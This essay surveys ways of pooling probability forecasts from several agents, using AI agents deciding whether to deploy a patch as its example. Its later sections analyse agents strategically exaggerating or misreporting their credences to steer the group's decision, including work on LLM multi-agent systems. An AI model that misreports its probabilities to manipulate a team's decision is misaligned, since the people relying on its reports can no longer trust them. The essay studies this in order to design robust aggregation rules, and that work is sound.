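In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) presents a different approach, developed with Tim Roughgarden, which assumes that the agents' pieces of evidence are informational substitutes. Simple averaging is good enough under that assumption, according to Kong's *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024). Neyman treats the case of a known prior separately, and the amount of extremizing he suggests depends on the number of agents.

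### A pool for each scoring rule

A team can also choose a pool to suit the way it scores forecasts. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) shows that each proper scoring rule has a matching pool. For a yes-or-no question, the team takes the score each agent would get if the event happened and subtracts the score it would get if the event didn't happen. The team then averages these differences across the agents and finds the credence whose difference equals that average.

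With the Brier score, the difference between the scores for the event happening and not happening is linear in the credence p, so the matching pool is linear. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the difference is ln p − ln(1 − p), the log-odds, and the matching pool is geometric.

The pool that matches the scoring rule guarantees the largest improvement over trusting one agent picked at random. With the Brier score, this is the linear pool. If the patch is safe, A's and B's penalties average 0.0563, and the linear pool's is 0.0506. If the patch is faulty, the penalties are 0.6063 and 0.6006. The pool is better by about 0.0056 in both cases. A higher credence would do worse if the patch were faulty, and a lower one would do worse if it were safe, so no other credence guarantees as large an improvement. With the logarithmic score, the geometric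 pool is better by 0.017 in both cases.

This guarantee requires no assumptions about the evidence, but it is small and does not protect against the much larger loss from answering 0.775 when the combined evidence supports 0.93.

Choosing a scoring rule partly means judging which errors matter. The Brier score hardly distinguishes a credence of 0.01 from one of 0.001, while the logarithmic score distinguishes them sharply. If dismissing a rare fault too confidently would badly harm the team, it has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score and the geometric pool.

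### Learning the weights

A team that makes many forecasts can learn how much weight to give each agent. After each outcome, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved its score. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that this works for any bounded proper scoring rule, provided the team uses the matching pool and that pool is well defined. The score is a concave function of the weights, so if no small change to the weights would improve it, no larger change would either.

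Over T forecasts, the team's total shortfall compared with the best fixed weights in hindsight grows at most in proportion to √T. The bound on the average shortfall per forecast therefore falls tenfold with a hundred times as many forecasts.

The logarithmic score is harder to handle because its penalties have no upper limit. An agent with half the weight could give a nearly zero probability to something that then happens, and the team might never make up the loss. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) show in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* that no method can guarantee a vanishing average shortfall against an opponent who controls both the forecasts and the outcomes. If the agents are calibrated, the total shortfall over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T log T. Approximate calibration is enough, as long as no agent understates an outcome's probability by more than a constant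 factor.

These guarantees are relative only to the best pool whose weights sum to 1. Such a pool can't extremize, so a team of agents with private evidence would learn only to perform as well as one whose probabilities are still too moderate. Lichtendahl and colleagues avoid this by fitting a base-rate term and weights that needn't sum to 1.

### Asking what the others will say

The agents may know the prior even if the team doesn't, and the team can learn much of it by asking each agent one more question. Kong studies pooling when each agent reports both its own credence and the credence it expects the other agent to report.

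Suppose A and B started at 0.5, with tests that are equally accurate on safe and faulty patches. A, now at 0.70, expects B's report to average 0.60. B, now at 0.85, expects A's to average 0.56. Each expects the other's report to be closer to the prior than its own because it doesn't know what the other has seen. If they had instead started at 0.9 and their tests had lowered them to 0.70 and 0.85, each would expect the other's report to average between 0.89 and 0.90.

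Kong suggests using the average of these expectations as the prior. In the two cases this gives group credences of 0.91 and 0.61, close to the right answers of 0.93 and 0.60. Without the extra question, the team couldn't tell the cases apart and would have answered 0.793 in both.

| Lowest guaranteed regret for two agents | Credences only | With expectations of each other's credences |
|---|---|---|
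| Independent evidence | 0.0225 to 0.0250 | 0.0014 to 0.0026 |
| One has seen everything the other has | 0.0225 | 0 |

The ranges for independent evidence also apply when the agents share some evidence, as long as their private evidence is independent, because the shared evidence acts as part of the prior. In the second row, the team can tell from the expectations which agent knows more. The team could also ask what each agent expects the other to expect, and so on. With independent evidence, the answers converge on the prior and the regret falls to zero, but with the matching coins every answer is 0.5.

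*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) uses similar information to combine multiple-choice answers from language models. Its method measures how often the models agree on a large set of questions, which requires no answer key, instead of asking them for predictions about each other.

If the models' errors are independent and there are at least three models, the team can work out each model's accuracy from these agreement rates. On two-option questions, for example, models that are right 90% and 80% of the time agree on 74% of questions, while models that are right 80% and 70% of the time agree on 62%. Ai and colleagues prove that, when errors are independent, the best weight for each model's vote on a two-option question is the log-odds of its accuracy.

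They also test the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters' predictions imply. This rule can find the right answer when most people in a crowd share a misconception, but in their model it does worse than a majority vote. They get better results by inverting the rule, replacing the prediction implied by a model's answer with the one that a different answer would have implied. In a simulation with two options and four agents that were right between 60% and 90% of the time, majority voting was right 85.1% of the time, the original rule 79.9% and the inverted rule 90.5%.

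The gains were smaller with real models. For GPT-4o and three other older models, weighting by estimated accuracy raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 89.3% to 90.4%. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer, it raised the score from 17.2% to 24.8%.

This method overestimates the accuracy of models that make the same mistakes, because those models agree more often. Ai and colleagues also combined eight models, two from each of four families. Weighting still beat majority voting on MMLU, by 88.6% to 87.2%, but it did worse than with the four stronger models alone. Adding weaker models can't lower the expected score when the weights are ideal, so the estimated weights were probably wrong, perhaps partly because models in the same family shared errors.

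## When an agent should defer instead of averaging

Sometimes one agent's credence should replace the others' rather than be combined with them. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent combination of experts' opinions*, define an expert, relative to you, as someone who shares your view of the world but knows more than you do. If she told you her opinion, you would adopt it as your own. This definition doesn't depend on credentials, so B could be an expert for A on this patch and not on the next one.

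### When one agent has seen everything the other has

Suppose A and B share a prior of 0.5. A has seen one test and raised its credence to 0.70. B has seen that test and a second one, and raised its credence to 0.85. B's credence already reflects all of A's evidence, so the group credence is 0.85 and the team should deploy.

A's 0.70 is the credence B held before its second test. Averaging the two numbers would discard some of the evidence from that test. It would also make the team wait and forgo an expected gain of 0.25.

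| What the agents have seen | Group credence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| B has seen all of A's evidence and more | 0.85 | Deploy |
| Their evidence is independent, with a prior of 0.5 | 0.93 | Deploy |
| A has seen all of B's evidence and more | 0.70 | Wait |
| Unknown, so the team averages | 0.775 | Wait |

In the third row, A's extra evidence counted against the patch and brought the credence down from 0.85. The better-informed agent is then the one whose credence is closer to 0.5, so the team can't identify the expert by looking for the more confident report. It needs to know who has read what. (Whether teams of language models follow a member they know to be better informed is a separate question, for experiments.)

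### Better information and better judgement

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes trusting a weather forecaster's information from trusting her judgement, which is how she forms opinions from that information. She may have all the data but misread it because she is drunk, or she may reason perfectly but lack a fact that you know. Philosophers sometimes call someone with more information a database expert and someone who reasons better an analyst expert.

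If you trust a forecaster's judgement but know something she doesn't, Elga advises adopting the credence she would have if she knew it too. He imagines that he has secretly been seeding the clouds, while the forecaster gives rain a 5% chance. He should adopt her credence in rain *given* that someone has seeded the clouds, rather than her 5%. Elga calls an adviser you treat this way a guru.

In the patch example, suppose B has read far more than A, but only A knows that the patch will run on an old server. B thinks there is a 0.20 chance that the server is old, and gives the patch a 0.65 chance of being safe on an old server and 0.90 on a new one, which together give 0.85. The team should use 0.65 and wait. A can get this number by telling B about the server and asking again, without sending B any of its own probabilities.

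The team might instead trust B's reading of the evidence but not its starting credence. If B moved from 0.71 to 0.85, its evidence multiplied the odds by about 2.3. If the team has good reason to start at 0.5, it can multiply its own odds by the same factor, which gives a probability of 0.70. To do this, the team needs B to report its credence before and after seeing the evidence.

Deferring fully to a report is much easier than treating it as ordinary evidence. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, imagines opening a weather app and finding a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday. You have probably never considered how likely a hurricane was, let alone how likely the app was to report exactly 30%, so you can't easily apply Bayes' rule, but you can simply adopt the 30%.

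As Roussos points out, deferring to the app means treating it as calibrated. This can be sensible even if the app is miscalibrated, because you may not know which way it errs and its forecast is still likely to be better than your own guess. But simple deference doesn't cover cases where two experts disagree.

### Why two experts can't have fixed weights

If each of two agents deserves deference when heard alone, no fixed average with positive weights can be right for both, unless they always agree. Call their credences a and b, and suppose the team's credence after hearing both is always the same weighted average of the two.

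1. After hearing only A, the team's credence is a. The team can't expect B's report to move it in a particular direction, since it should then have moved already. So its final credence must equal a on average.
2. The final credence is a weighted average of a and b. It can equal a on average only if B's report does too, given what A said.
3. By the same reasoning, A's report must equal b on average, given what B said.
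4. Step 2 implies that the expected value of ab equals that of a². Step 3 implies that it also equals that of b². The expected value of (a − b)², which is a² − 2ab + b², is therefore zero, so the agents never differ.

In the patch example, with independent tests and a prior of 0.5, a team that has heard A report 0.70 expects B's report to average 0.60, as before. If the team plans to take the midpoint of the two reports, it will end up at 0.65 on average, although it has no reason to expect its credence to fall from 0.70. Multiplying the odds avoids this problem because the results average 0.70.

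If either A or B has proof that the patch is faulty, that agent reports 0, and the team should give its report all the weight, whatever the other agent says. The right weights depend on what the agents report, so the team can't fix them in advance.

Satopää's theorem about calibrated forecasters is closely related, because an agent deserves deference when the team regards it as calibrated. The result still holds if the team gives some positive weight to its own prior. Given either agent's report, the team would have to expect the other agent's report to be further from the prior than the one it has seen, and this can't be true for both reports.

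The weight on the prior can be negative, however. In the earlier case, where A and B had each watched 100 patches and started with a uniform prior over the rate of safe ones, the exact rule gives each report a weight of 0.505 and the prior of 0.5 a weight of −0.01. Plain averaging came so close because its weights, 0.5 on each report and 0 on the prior, are almost the same.

Averaging also makes sense when the team knows that one agent has seen everything the other has, but doesn't know which agent that is. If the team has heard both reports and thinks the two agents are equally likely to be the better informed, its credence should be halfway between 0.70 and 0.85. Each agent's weight is then the probability that it is the better informed, and the weights can change with the reports. None of this applies to agents that interpret the same evidence differently, because the proof assumes that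 each agent knows something the team doesn't.

### Letting the other agent decide

Copying all of an expert's credences can be impossible if the expert doubts itself. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert modest if it is not certain that its own opinions are the ones to defer to. Suppose B is only 70% sure of this. If you learn that B's opinions are the ones to defer to, you should be certain of it, so you can't also adopt B's 70% credence.

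One popular fix is to adopt the credences an expert would have after learning its own credences. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule can mean deferring to an adviser that is always wrong. In their example there are two possibilities, and the adviser gives whichever is true a probability of only 0.2. If it learned its own credences, it could work out the truth, so it counts as an expert under the rule. But if you let it choose which possibility to bet on at even money, it would lose every time, while choosing for yourself would break even on average.

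They propose instead that you defer to an agent when, for every decision, you would rather let it decide for you than decide with your own credences. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. Under total trust, for any quantity and any number t, if you learn that the agent's estimate of the quantity is at least t, your own estimate should then be at least t too. Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the agent's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure.

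Suppose the team must choose between deploying a patch and waiting, and B would deploy any patch it gives at least a 0.8 probability of being safe. If fewer than 80% of those patches are safe, the team would do better never to deploy than to let B decide. If more than 80% of the patches B rates below 0.8 are safe, the team would do better always to deploy. Otherwise, letting B decide is at least as good as either fixed policy.

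Total trust doesn't require agreement with each report. Suppose the team has this record of 100 patches:

| B's credence | Patches | Safe | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 0.85 | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 0.30 | 50 | 10 | 20% |

A knows only that 55 of the 100 patches were safe, so on its own it would always wait and gain nothing. B would deploy 50 patches, 45 of them safe, for an average gain of 0.25 per patch across all 100. The record also passes the test at every other threshold, so A should prefer to let B decide, whatever the payoffs.

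The team can do better still by checking B's credence against the record. Only 75% of the patches B rated at 0.85 were safe, so the team should wait on those and deploy the 30 that B rated at 0.95, which raises the average gain to 0.30. B's 0.85 for the current patch is then a reason to wait, even though B is a much better forecaster than A. A should hand the decision to B when A can't correct B's reports, perhaps because A must commit before seeing them.

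Trusting an agent about individual events isn't always enough for decisions with more than two outcomes. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possibilities in which the adviser passes the threshold test for every event, even conditional on other events. Yet the adviser would always accept a gamble paying 29, −3 or −13, although its expected value is −0.26 by your own credences. If a memory leak and data corruption caused different losses, the team would need to check B's record on expected losses as well as on whether patches were safe.

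### When equals disagree

Now suppose A and B have read the same log, started from the same prior and been equally reliable in the past. Elga defends the equal weight view, on which each should think the other as likely to be right as itself.

In Elga's main argument, you and a friend watch a series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. If you were entitled to be 70% confident in your own verdict each time you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you would believe you had been right about 70 times. You would conclude that you were the better judge, even though nobody had ever told you a result. Elga calls this absurd, and his argument is hard to answer. An agent that discounts its colleagues for disagreeing with it will likewise gradually conclude that it needn't listen to them.

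The view tells you to set your confidence that you are right to what it would have been before you thought about the question, given the circumstances of the disagreement. This doesn't always mean averaging credences. If you know your friend reasons poorly in hot weather, and you would have been 80% sure beforehand that she would be the mistaken one in any hot-weather dispute, you should be 80% sure of it when such a dispute happens. For software agents, a relevant circumstance might be that B's context window cut off the end of the log. A should then judge B by its record on truncated logs.

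This also explains why you can reject an absurd answer from someone you consider as reliable as yourself. If you calculate that each person's share of a modest restaurant bill is $28 and your friend says $280, you needn't think the two answers equally likely. Before doing the sum, you would have expected to be right in any dispute where your friend's answer looked absurd to you. But if your answer looks just as absurd to her, and each of you has been right in half of such disputes, the two answers are equally likely.

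For the patch, the view gives a group credence of 0.775 if the team thinks that exactly one agent read the log correctly and that each is equally likely to have done so. If B had been right in 80% of similar disputes, the group credence would be 0.82 and the team should deploy.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view depends only on how opinions are distributed, so two people who have both misread the evidence could make their conclusion reasonable just by holding it. On Kelly's Total Evidence View, what is reasonable to believe also depends on what the original evidence supports. This seems right as a standard for judging the team afterwards, but it is harder to follow at the time, because the agent that misread the log also believes that the evidence supports its conclusion. In practice, it is a good reason to reread the log before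 averaging.

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, argues that anyone who accepts the equal weight view must become less confident in it, because not everyone accepts it. A team can still adopt the rule for its results without being certain that the view is correct.

An agent should usually defer to a large majority of its equals. If 99 people who are as good at arithmetic as you are all get the same answer and you get a different one, Elga says you should become extremely confident in theirs. But he has in mind people who worked independently, whereas 99 samples from one language model could all contain the same misreading.

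Elga's treatment of politics is less convincing. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and he says Ann needn't count Beth as an equal because Ann thinks Beth is wrong about many related questions. But Ann is again marking Beth down for disagreeing with her, and no outcome will settle the related questions either. Teams that deploy patches, by contrast, find out which ones were faulty.

### Track records, guesses and abstention

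A team needs a long record to rely on a narrow margin. If 85% of the patches that B rated at 0.85 were safe, the team would need about 140 such patches to be 95% confident that the true rate was above 0.8. A shorter record might still show that B is better than A, but not that its 0.85 justifies deploying.

The record is useful only if B says when it has no evidence. Suppose B sometimes guesses 0.85 without running its test, and half of the patches it guesses about are safe. The team can rely on B's 0.85 to deploy only if fewer than one in seven of its 0.85s are these guesses.

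Training may make this worse. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) recounts an argument by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI that grading answers only as right or wrong encourages language models to guess, because "I don't know" never earns credit.

A team can measure each agent's guess rate, which is how often it answers when it doesn't know the correct answer. This rate is evidence about whether the agent admits ignorance, but it doesn't show how far to trust its answers. Suppose one model knows the answer to 90 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 10, a guess rate of 60%. A second model knows 30 and guesses wrongly on 7 of the other 70, a rate of 10%. The first is wrong in 6% of the answers it gives and the second in 19%. The guess rate also doesn't account for stated probabilities. An agent that doesn't know the answer to a yes-or-no question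 and gives its answer a 50% chance hasn't misled anyone, but it still counts as guessing.

An agent that knows it is unreliable can abstain. Karge extends the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a majority of independent voters, each right more than half the time, becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. In Karge's version, each agent has a fixed reliability that it doesn't know. It practises on a series of yes-or-no tasks, learns after each one whether it was right, and votes on the final task only if it is confident enough that its reliability exceeds 0.5.

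Karge proves that the majority still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, under three main conditions. The agents' errors must be independent, their average reliability must stay above 0.5 by some margin, and every agent with a reliability of at least 0.5 must have some minimum chance of voting.

In Karge's simulations, half the agents are right 35% of the time and half are right 75% of the time, and each gets 19 practice tasks. If agents start with a uniform prior over their own reliability and vote only if they think it is probably above 0.5, they need at least 10 practice successes to vote. About 99% of the stronger agents and 9% of the weaker ones reach that threshold, which raises the voters' average reliability from 0.55 to 0.72. With 50 agents, the majority is then right about 99% of the time, compared with about 73% if everyone votes.

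The theorem guarantees much less. It gives these 50 agents at least a 17% chance of a correct majority, and guaranteeing 95% takes nearly 800 agents. Karge's simulations show that setting the confidence threshold too high also does harm. If agents had to be 99.9% confident, only about 11% of the stronger ones would vote.

Abstaining is a crude way to set weights because it can discard useful evidence. If an agent is reliably wrong 65% of the time, its answer is evidence for the opposite one. Karge's agents also judge only their general ability, not whether they can answer a particular question, which is what people usually want from a language model that says "I don't know". Karge leaves tests on language models to future work.

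When agents on a team have different evidence, an agent can be wrong to abstain even if it has little to add. Suppose A and B each start from a prior of 0.5 and reach 0.70 through independent tests. Their combined evidence supports 0.84, but if either stays silent, the team remains at 0.70 and keeps waiting. A would lose nothing by staying silent if B had already seen all of A's evidence.

### Conditions for deferring, pooling and checking

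The choice depends mainly on who has seen what, and then on who reads it better.

| What the team knows | What it should do | The patch |
|---|---|---|
| B has seen all of A's evidence, reads it at least as well, and has a good record at this level of confidence | Adopt B's credence | 0.85, deploy |
| As above, but A has one fact that B lacks | Give B the fact and ask again | 0.65 with the old server, wait |
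| B forecasts better than A, but A can't see or correct its credences | Let B decide | B deploys |
| Each has independent evidence, and the team knows the prior | Multiply the odds, correcting for the prior | 0.93 with a prior of 0.5, deploy |
| Both have the same evidence and equal records, and can't recheck it | Average | 0.775, wait |

If the team can't tell which row it is in, it should find out whenever the answer could change the decision and the expected gain outweighs the effort of asking. Suppose it knows that one agent has seen everything the other has, but thinks each is equally likely to be that agent. Without asking, its credence is 0.775, so it waits and gains nothing. If it asks, there is a 50% chance that the answer is B, in which case it deploys and expects to gain 0.25. Asking is therefore worth 0.125, an eighth of the gain from a safe patch, and only requires each agent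 to list the tests it has read.

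## Why agents with the same goal may still misreport their probabilities

The pooling rules so far give sensible answers only if the agents report their credences honestly. An agent that shares the team's goal may still misreport to serve that goal, if it thinks honest reports would lead to the wrong decision. Suppose A and B each think their own credence is correct, and the team deploys if the average of their reports exceeds 0.8. Honest reports average 0.775, so the team will wait. B thinks waiting would forgo an expected gain of 0.25, and it can make the team deploy by reporting any number above 0.90.

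A can do the same. It expects deployment to leave the team 0.5 worse off, and it can always block the patch by reporting less than 0.60, because the average then stays below 0.8 even if B reports 1. The cautious agent can get its way because the threshold is high. With a threshold of 0.2, an agent that wanted to deploy could force deployment by reporting more than 0.40.

In a larger team, the agents that want to deploy report 1 and the others report 0. The reports then work as votes rather than probabilities, because their average is the share of agents in favour. The team deploys only if that share exceeds 80%.

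The geometric pool doesn't solve the problem. If A reports 0.70, B can force deployment by reporting just 0.88. Because log-odds have no upper or lower limit, each agent can keep answering the other's report with a more extreme one. *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* finds that, when a decision depends on the average of the reports, only a limit on permitted reports can end such a cycle. If the team accepted only reports between 0.01 and 0.99, A could again block the patch by reporting 0.13 or less.

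### Dividing a budget

*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) studies a team whose decision changes with every small change in the group credence. The members care about the same wealth and have the same attitude to risk. They know each other's credences but don't treat them as evidence. The planner who pools their reports doesn't know their true credences.

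Suppose the team divides one unit of money between a launch, which pays off only if the patch is safe, and repairs, which pay off only if it is faulty. If it spends x on the launch, it ends up with x if the patch is safe and 1 − x if it is faulty. Its utility is the logarithm of what it ends up with, so a team with group credence q maximizes

q ln x + (1 − q) ln(1 − x).

At the maximum, q/x equals (1 − q)/(1 − x), which means that x = q. An agent with credence p therefore wants the team to spend p on the launch, and the team will do so only if the group credence is p. With two agents and a simple average, the agent's best report is

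2p − the other agent's report,

or the nearest permitted value if this falls below 0 or above 1.

If A reports 0.70, B's best report is 1. A's best reply is 1.40 − 1 = 0.40. B would now like to report 1.30, but it can't go above 1, so neither agent has any reason to change its report. The group acts on 0.70 instead of the 0.775 it would have used if both had been honest. This leaves B worse off by its own estimate, and the planner sees a much larger disagreement than exists. With only two worlds, any other shared risk-averse utility would lead to the same reports, because each agent would still want the group to adopt its credence.

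*Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern is general. When each agent wants a different average, all but at most one of them end up reporting the lowest or highest number allowed. If one agent reports a number in between, the average equals the number that agent wanted, as it did for A. The agents can reach this outcome by adjusting their reports in turn, without knowing what the others want.

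For n agents and two worlds, Chambers and colleagues show that the group acts on the median of a set made up of the agents' credences and n − 1 "phantom" values, which are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. Each phantom is the average report when some agents report 1 and the rest report 0. For A and B the only phantom is 0.5, so the group acts on the median of 0.5, 0.70 and 0.85, which is 0.70.

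Adding a third agent that agrees with B doesn't change the result. The phantoms are now 1/3 and 2/3, and the median is still 0.70. Honest reports would have averaged 0.80, but A reports 0.10 and the other two report 1, so the average is A's true probability of 0.70.

The equilibrium reports also match the bets in a parimutuel market, the system used at racetracks, where the winners share all the money staked. Suppose A and B each have $1 to bet. B bets it all on "safe", while A bets $0.40 on "safe" and $0.60 on "faulty". Of the $2 staked, $1.40 is on "safe", which implies a 0.70 probability of "safe". At those odds B thinks "safe" is a bargain and A thinks both bets are fair, so neither wants to change its bets.

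With three or more worlds, exaggeration can leave every agent worse off. Suppose the team is dividing its money among three components that might contain a fault. A thinks the fault is equally likely to be in the parser or the network code, and B thinks it is equally likely to be in the network code or the database.

| | Parser | Network code | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's credence | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
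| B's credence | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Honest average | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A's equilibrium report | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B's equilibrium report | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Equilibrium average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Both agents prefer the average of their honest probabilities. But each understates its suspicion of the network code because it can rely on the other to support spending there.

### Rules that strategic agents can carry out

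A planner who expects agents to be strategic could look for a Nash-implementable rule. A rule is Nash-implementable if the planner can design a game in which every equilibrium leads to the answer the rule would give for the agents' true credences. Chambers and colleagues prove that any such rule must satisfy recursive invariance, which means that if some agents move part or all of the way towards the group credence, the group credence stays the same. The simple average doesn't satisfy this condition, because if A moved from 0.70 to the group's 0.775, the average would rise to 0.81.

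With three or more agents, a rule is implementable if it satisfies recursive invariance and adopts any credence held by all the agents but one. The geometric median, which is the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance from the agents' own, meets both conditions when the number of agents is odd. It is unrelated to the geometric pool. The phantom median satisfies recursive invariance but fails the second condition, since it let A override two agents that agreed on 0.85. It is still implementable, because strategic agents produce it whenever a planner averages their reports.

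The game in the general proof is cumbersome because every agent reports everyone's credences as well as its own. If one agent's report differs from the others', it can change the outcome only to one it would like less if it held the credence the others attribute to it. This works only if the agents know each other's credences.

### When misreporting helps the team

All these conflicts arise because the agents don't learn from each other's credences. Suppose instead that A and B share a prior of 0.5 and know that their tests are independent. Then both want the team to act on 0.93, instead of A wanting 0.70 and B wanting 0.85. Their only reason to misreport is to correct a poor pooling rule.

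The simple average is a poor rule here because, with honest reports, it never exceeds 0.775 and the team never deploys. B can correct for this by reporting 1 whenever its test passes. The average is then 0.85 if A's test also passed and 0.65 if it failed, so the team deploys exactly when it should. The team's average gain per patch rises from 0 to 0.21.

An agent can also misreport to let another agent decide. If A knows that B has seen all of A's evidence, A should report 0.8, the threshold. The average will then exceed 0.8 exactly when B's report does.

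Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) found a similar problem with voting in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. They showed that sincere voting need not be an equilibrium even when all the voters want the same thing. A vote matters only if it is decisive, so a rational voter should consider how the others must have voted for that to happen, and what can be inferred from those votes.

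Suppose three agents start with a credence of 0.5 and run independent tests that are each right 85% of the time. The team deploys only if all three vote to deploy. An agent whose test failed should still vote to deploy, because its vote matters only if the other two vote to deploy, which they will do only if their tests passed. Two passes and one failure support a credence of 0.85.

| Votes needed to deploy | Agents that always vote to deploy | Average gain per patch |
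|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 0.30 |
| Three | One | 0.32 |
| Three | Two | 0.13 |
| Three | All three | −1.50 |
| Two | None | 0.35 |

The team gains if one agent ignores its own test, but it loses heavily if all three follow the same reasoning and deploy every patch. Copies of one model could easily make this mistake, so they would need to agree in advance which one will ignore its test.

In 1998, however, Andrew McLennan showed that when agents share both their payoffs and their prior, the best combination of strategies available to them is always an equilibrium. If one agent could gain by changing its strategy, the whole team would gain, so the combination wouldn't have been the best. In the table, the best combination under the three-vote rule has one agent always vote to deploy. But there are worse equilibria too. If all three agents always vote to wait, none can change the outcome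 alone, and the team gains nothing.

A better rule can make strategic voting unnecessary. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) proves that if a rule is the best possible for honest votes, no voter can improve the result by voting dishonestly. If a voter could, the team could improve the rule by building that voter's strategy into it. With three equally good tests, the best rule is to require two votes, which yields 0.35 without any misreporting.

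When voters differ in ability, the best rule may need to give them different weights. In one of Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's examples, a committee of two must identify which of two states is true. One member is always right, the other is nearly always right, and ties go to the state that was initially slightly more likely. The weaker member should always vote for the initially less likely state, because this leaves the decision to the other member. In another example, a committee of three decides by majority, and only one member is infallible. Neither of the others can improve the result alone, but together they can make it perfect by always casting opposite votes.

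Where possible, a team should improve its rule for combining probabilities instead of relying on agents to compensate for it. A misreport that compensates for a flaw in one rule can do harm under another. If the team switched to multiplying odds while B still reported 1 after every passed test, the team would be certain that every patch that passed was safe.

### Changing the questions or the timing

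An agent can also steer the decision without misreporting anything. Splitting "faulty" in two raised the geometric pool enough for the team to deploy. A could lower the pool by splitting "safe" according to whether the patch also makes the software faster, which is irrelevant to the decision. Suppose A gives "safe and faster" a probability of 0.65 and "safe but no faster" 0.05, while B gives them 0.10 and 0.75. The pooled probability that the patch is safe falls from 0.784 to 0.68, although the agents' individual probabilities that it is safe are still 0.70 and 0.85.

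The linear pool prevents this, but because it isn't externally Bayesian, agents can gain by choosing when to release evidence. Suppose A's credence is 0.20 and B's is 0.90, and B holds a test result that is four times as likely if the patch is safe. For simplicity, assume B's 0.90 doesn't yet reflect the result. If B shares it before the team pools, their credences become 0.50 and 0.97, which average 0.74, and the team waits. If B shares it after the team has pooled to 0.55, the group's credence rises to 0.83 and the team deploys. With credences as close as 0.70 and 0.85, the timing changes the decision only if the group's credence is very near the threshold.

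Dietrich and List add that someone may be able to manipulate the group by controlling which agents get information. The earlier bug report would lower the linear pool from 0.775 to 0.28 if both agents read it, but to 0.52 if only A read it. A team can make such tactics harder by settling the list of worlds before anyone reports a credence and by sending new evidence to every agent as soon as it arrives.

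### Median rules

Taking the median of the agents' reports removes the motive to exaggerate about a single yes-or-no question. Suppose three agents have credences of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90, so the median is 0.85. The first agent wants a lower group credence, but lowering its report leaves the median unchanged. It can move the median only by reporting more than 0.85, which would raise it. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that any rule that treats agents alike and removes this motive must take the median of their reports and some fixed numbers, called phantoms.

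With two agents, the median needs a phantom, which is a fixed extra report, between 0 and 1. Otherwise the group just takes the lower or higher report. The phantom's position can determine whether the group deploys. With a phantom at 0.5, A and B can report honestly and the group gets 0.70, the same as if they had exaggerated under averaging. With a phantom at 0.82, the group gets 0.82 and deploys.

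*Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) extends the method to ordered outcomes, such as levels of damage. For each level, the team takes a median of the agents' probabilities that damage will not exceed it. No agent can move any of these group probabilities closer to its own by misreporting. This protects decisions that depend on the chance that damage exceeds a threshold, even if nobody knows the threshold in advance.

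One version, the proportional-cumulative rule, uses the same phantoms as Chambers and colleagues' formula. It is the only rule of this type that gives the simple average whenever each agent is certain of a single outcome. But it can rule out things that every agent considers possible:

| | No damage | Minor damage | Major damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Second agent | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
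| Group | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Laraki and Varloot prove that some of these drawbacks are unavoidable. If the outcomes lie on a continuous scale, no rule of this type can both respect whole-opinion unanimity and give some probability to everything that any agent thinks possible. If the rule must also satisfy event-wise independence, it must let one agent dictate the result.

In *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2023) consider the stronger requirement that no agent can move the group's probability for any event towards its own by misreporting. If the agents assign probabilities to more than just a single claim and its negation, only dictatorial rules satisfy both this requirement and whole-opinion unanimity. The proof shows that the two requirements together imply event-wise independence and therefore linear pooling. But any agent with only part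 of the weight in a linear pool can manipulate it by exaggerating.

This theorem isn't much of an obstacle for the patch, because only one probability affects the decision. A bigger problem is that median rules discard information from agents that are willing to learn from each other. If A and B have independent evidence and a prior of 0.5, the median with a phantom at 0.5 is still 0.70, but the combined probability should be 0.93.

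### Scoring each agent's forecast

A team could instead use a proper scoring rule to reward each agent for the accuracy of its own forecast, but B also cares whether the patch is deployed. To get it deployed when A reports 0.70, B has to overstate its probability by just over 0.05. This adds about 0.0025 to B's expected Brier penalty, while B values deployment at 0.25. B would therefore report honestly only if the score counted for about 100 times as much as the patch.

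Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* that no fixed weight on the score is always enough to prevent misreporting. The penalty for a small exaggeration is proportional to the square of its size, but an agent gets the full benefit of crossing a threshold as soon as it crosses. An agent close enough to the threshold can therefore always gain by exaggerating.

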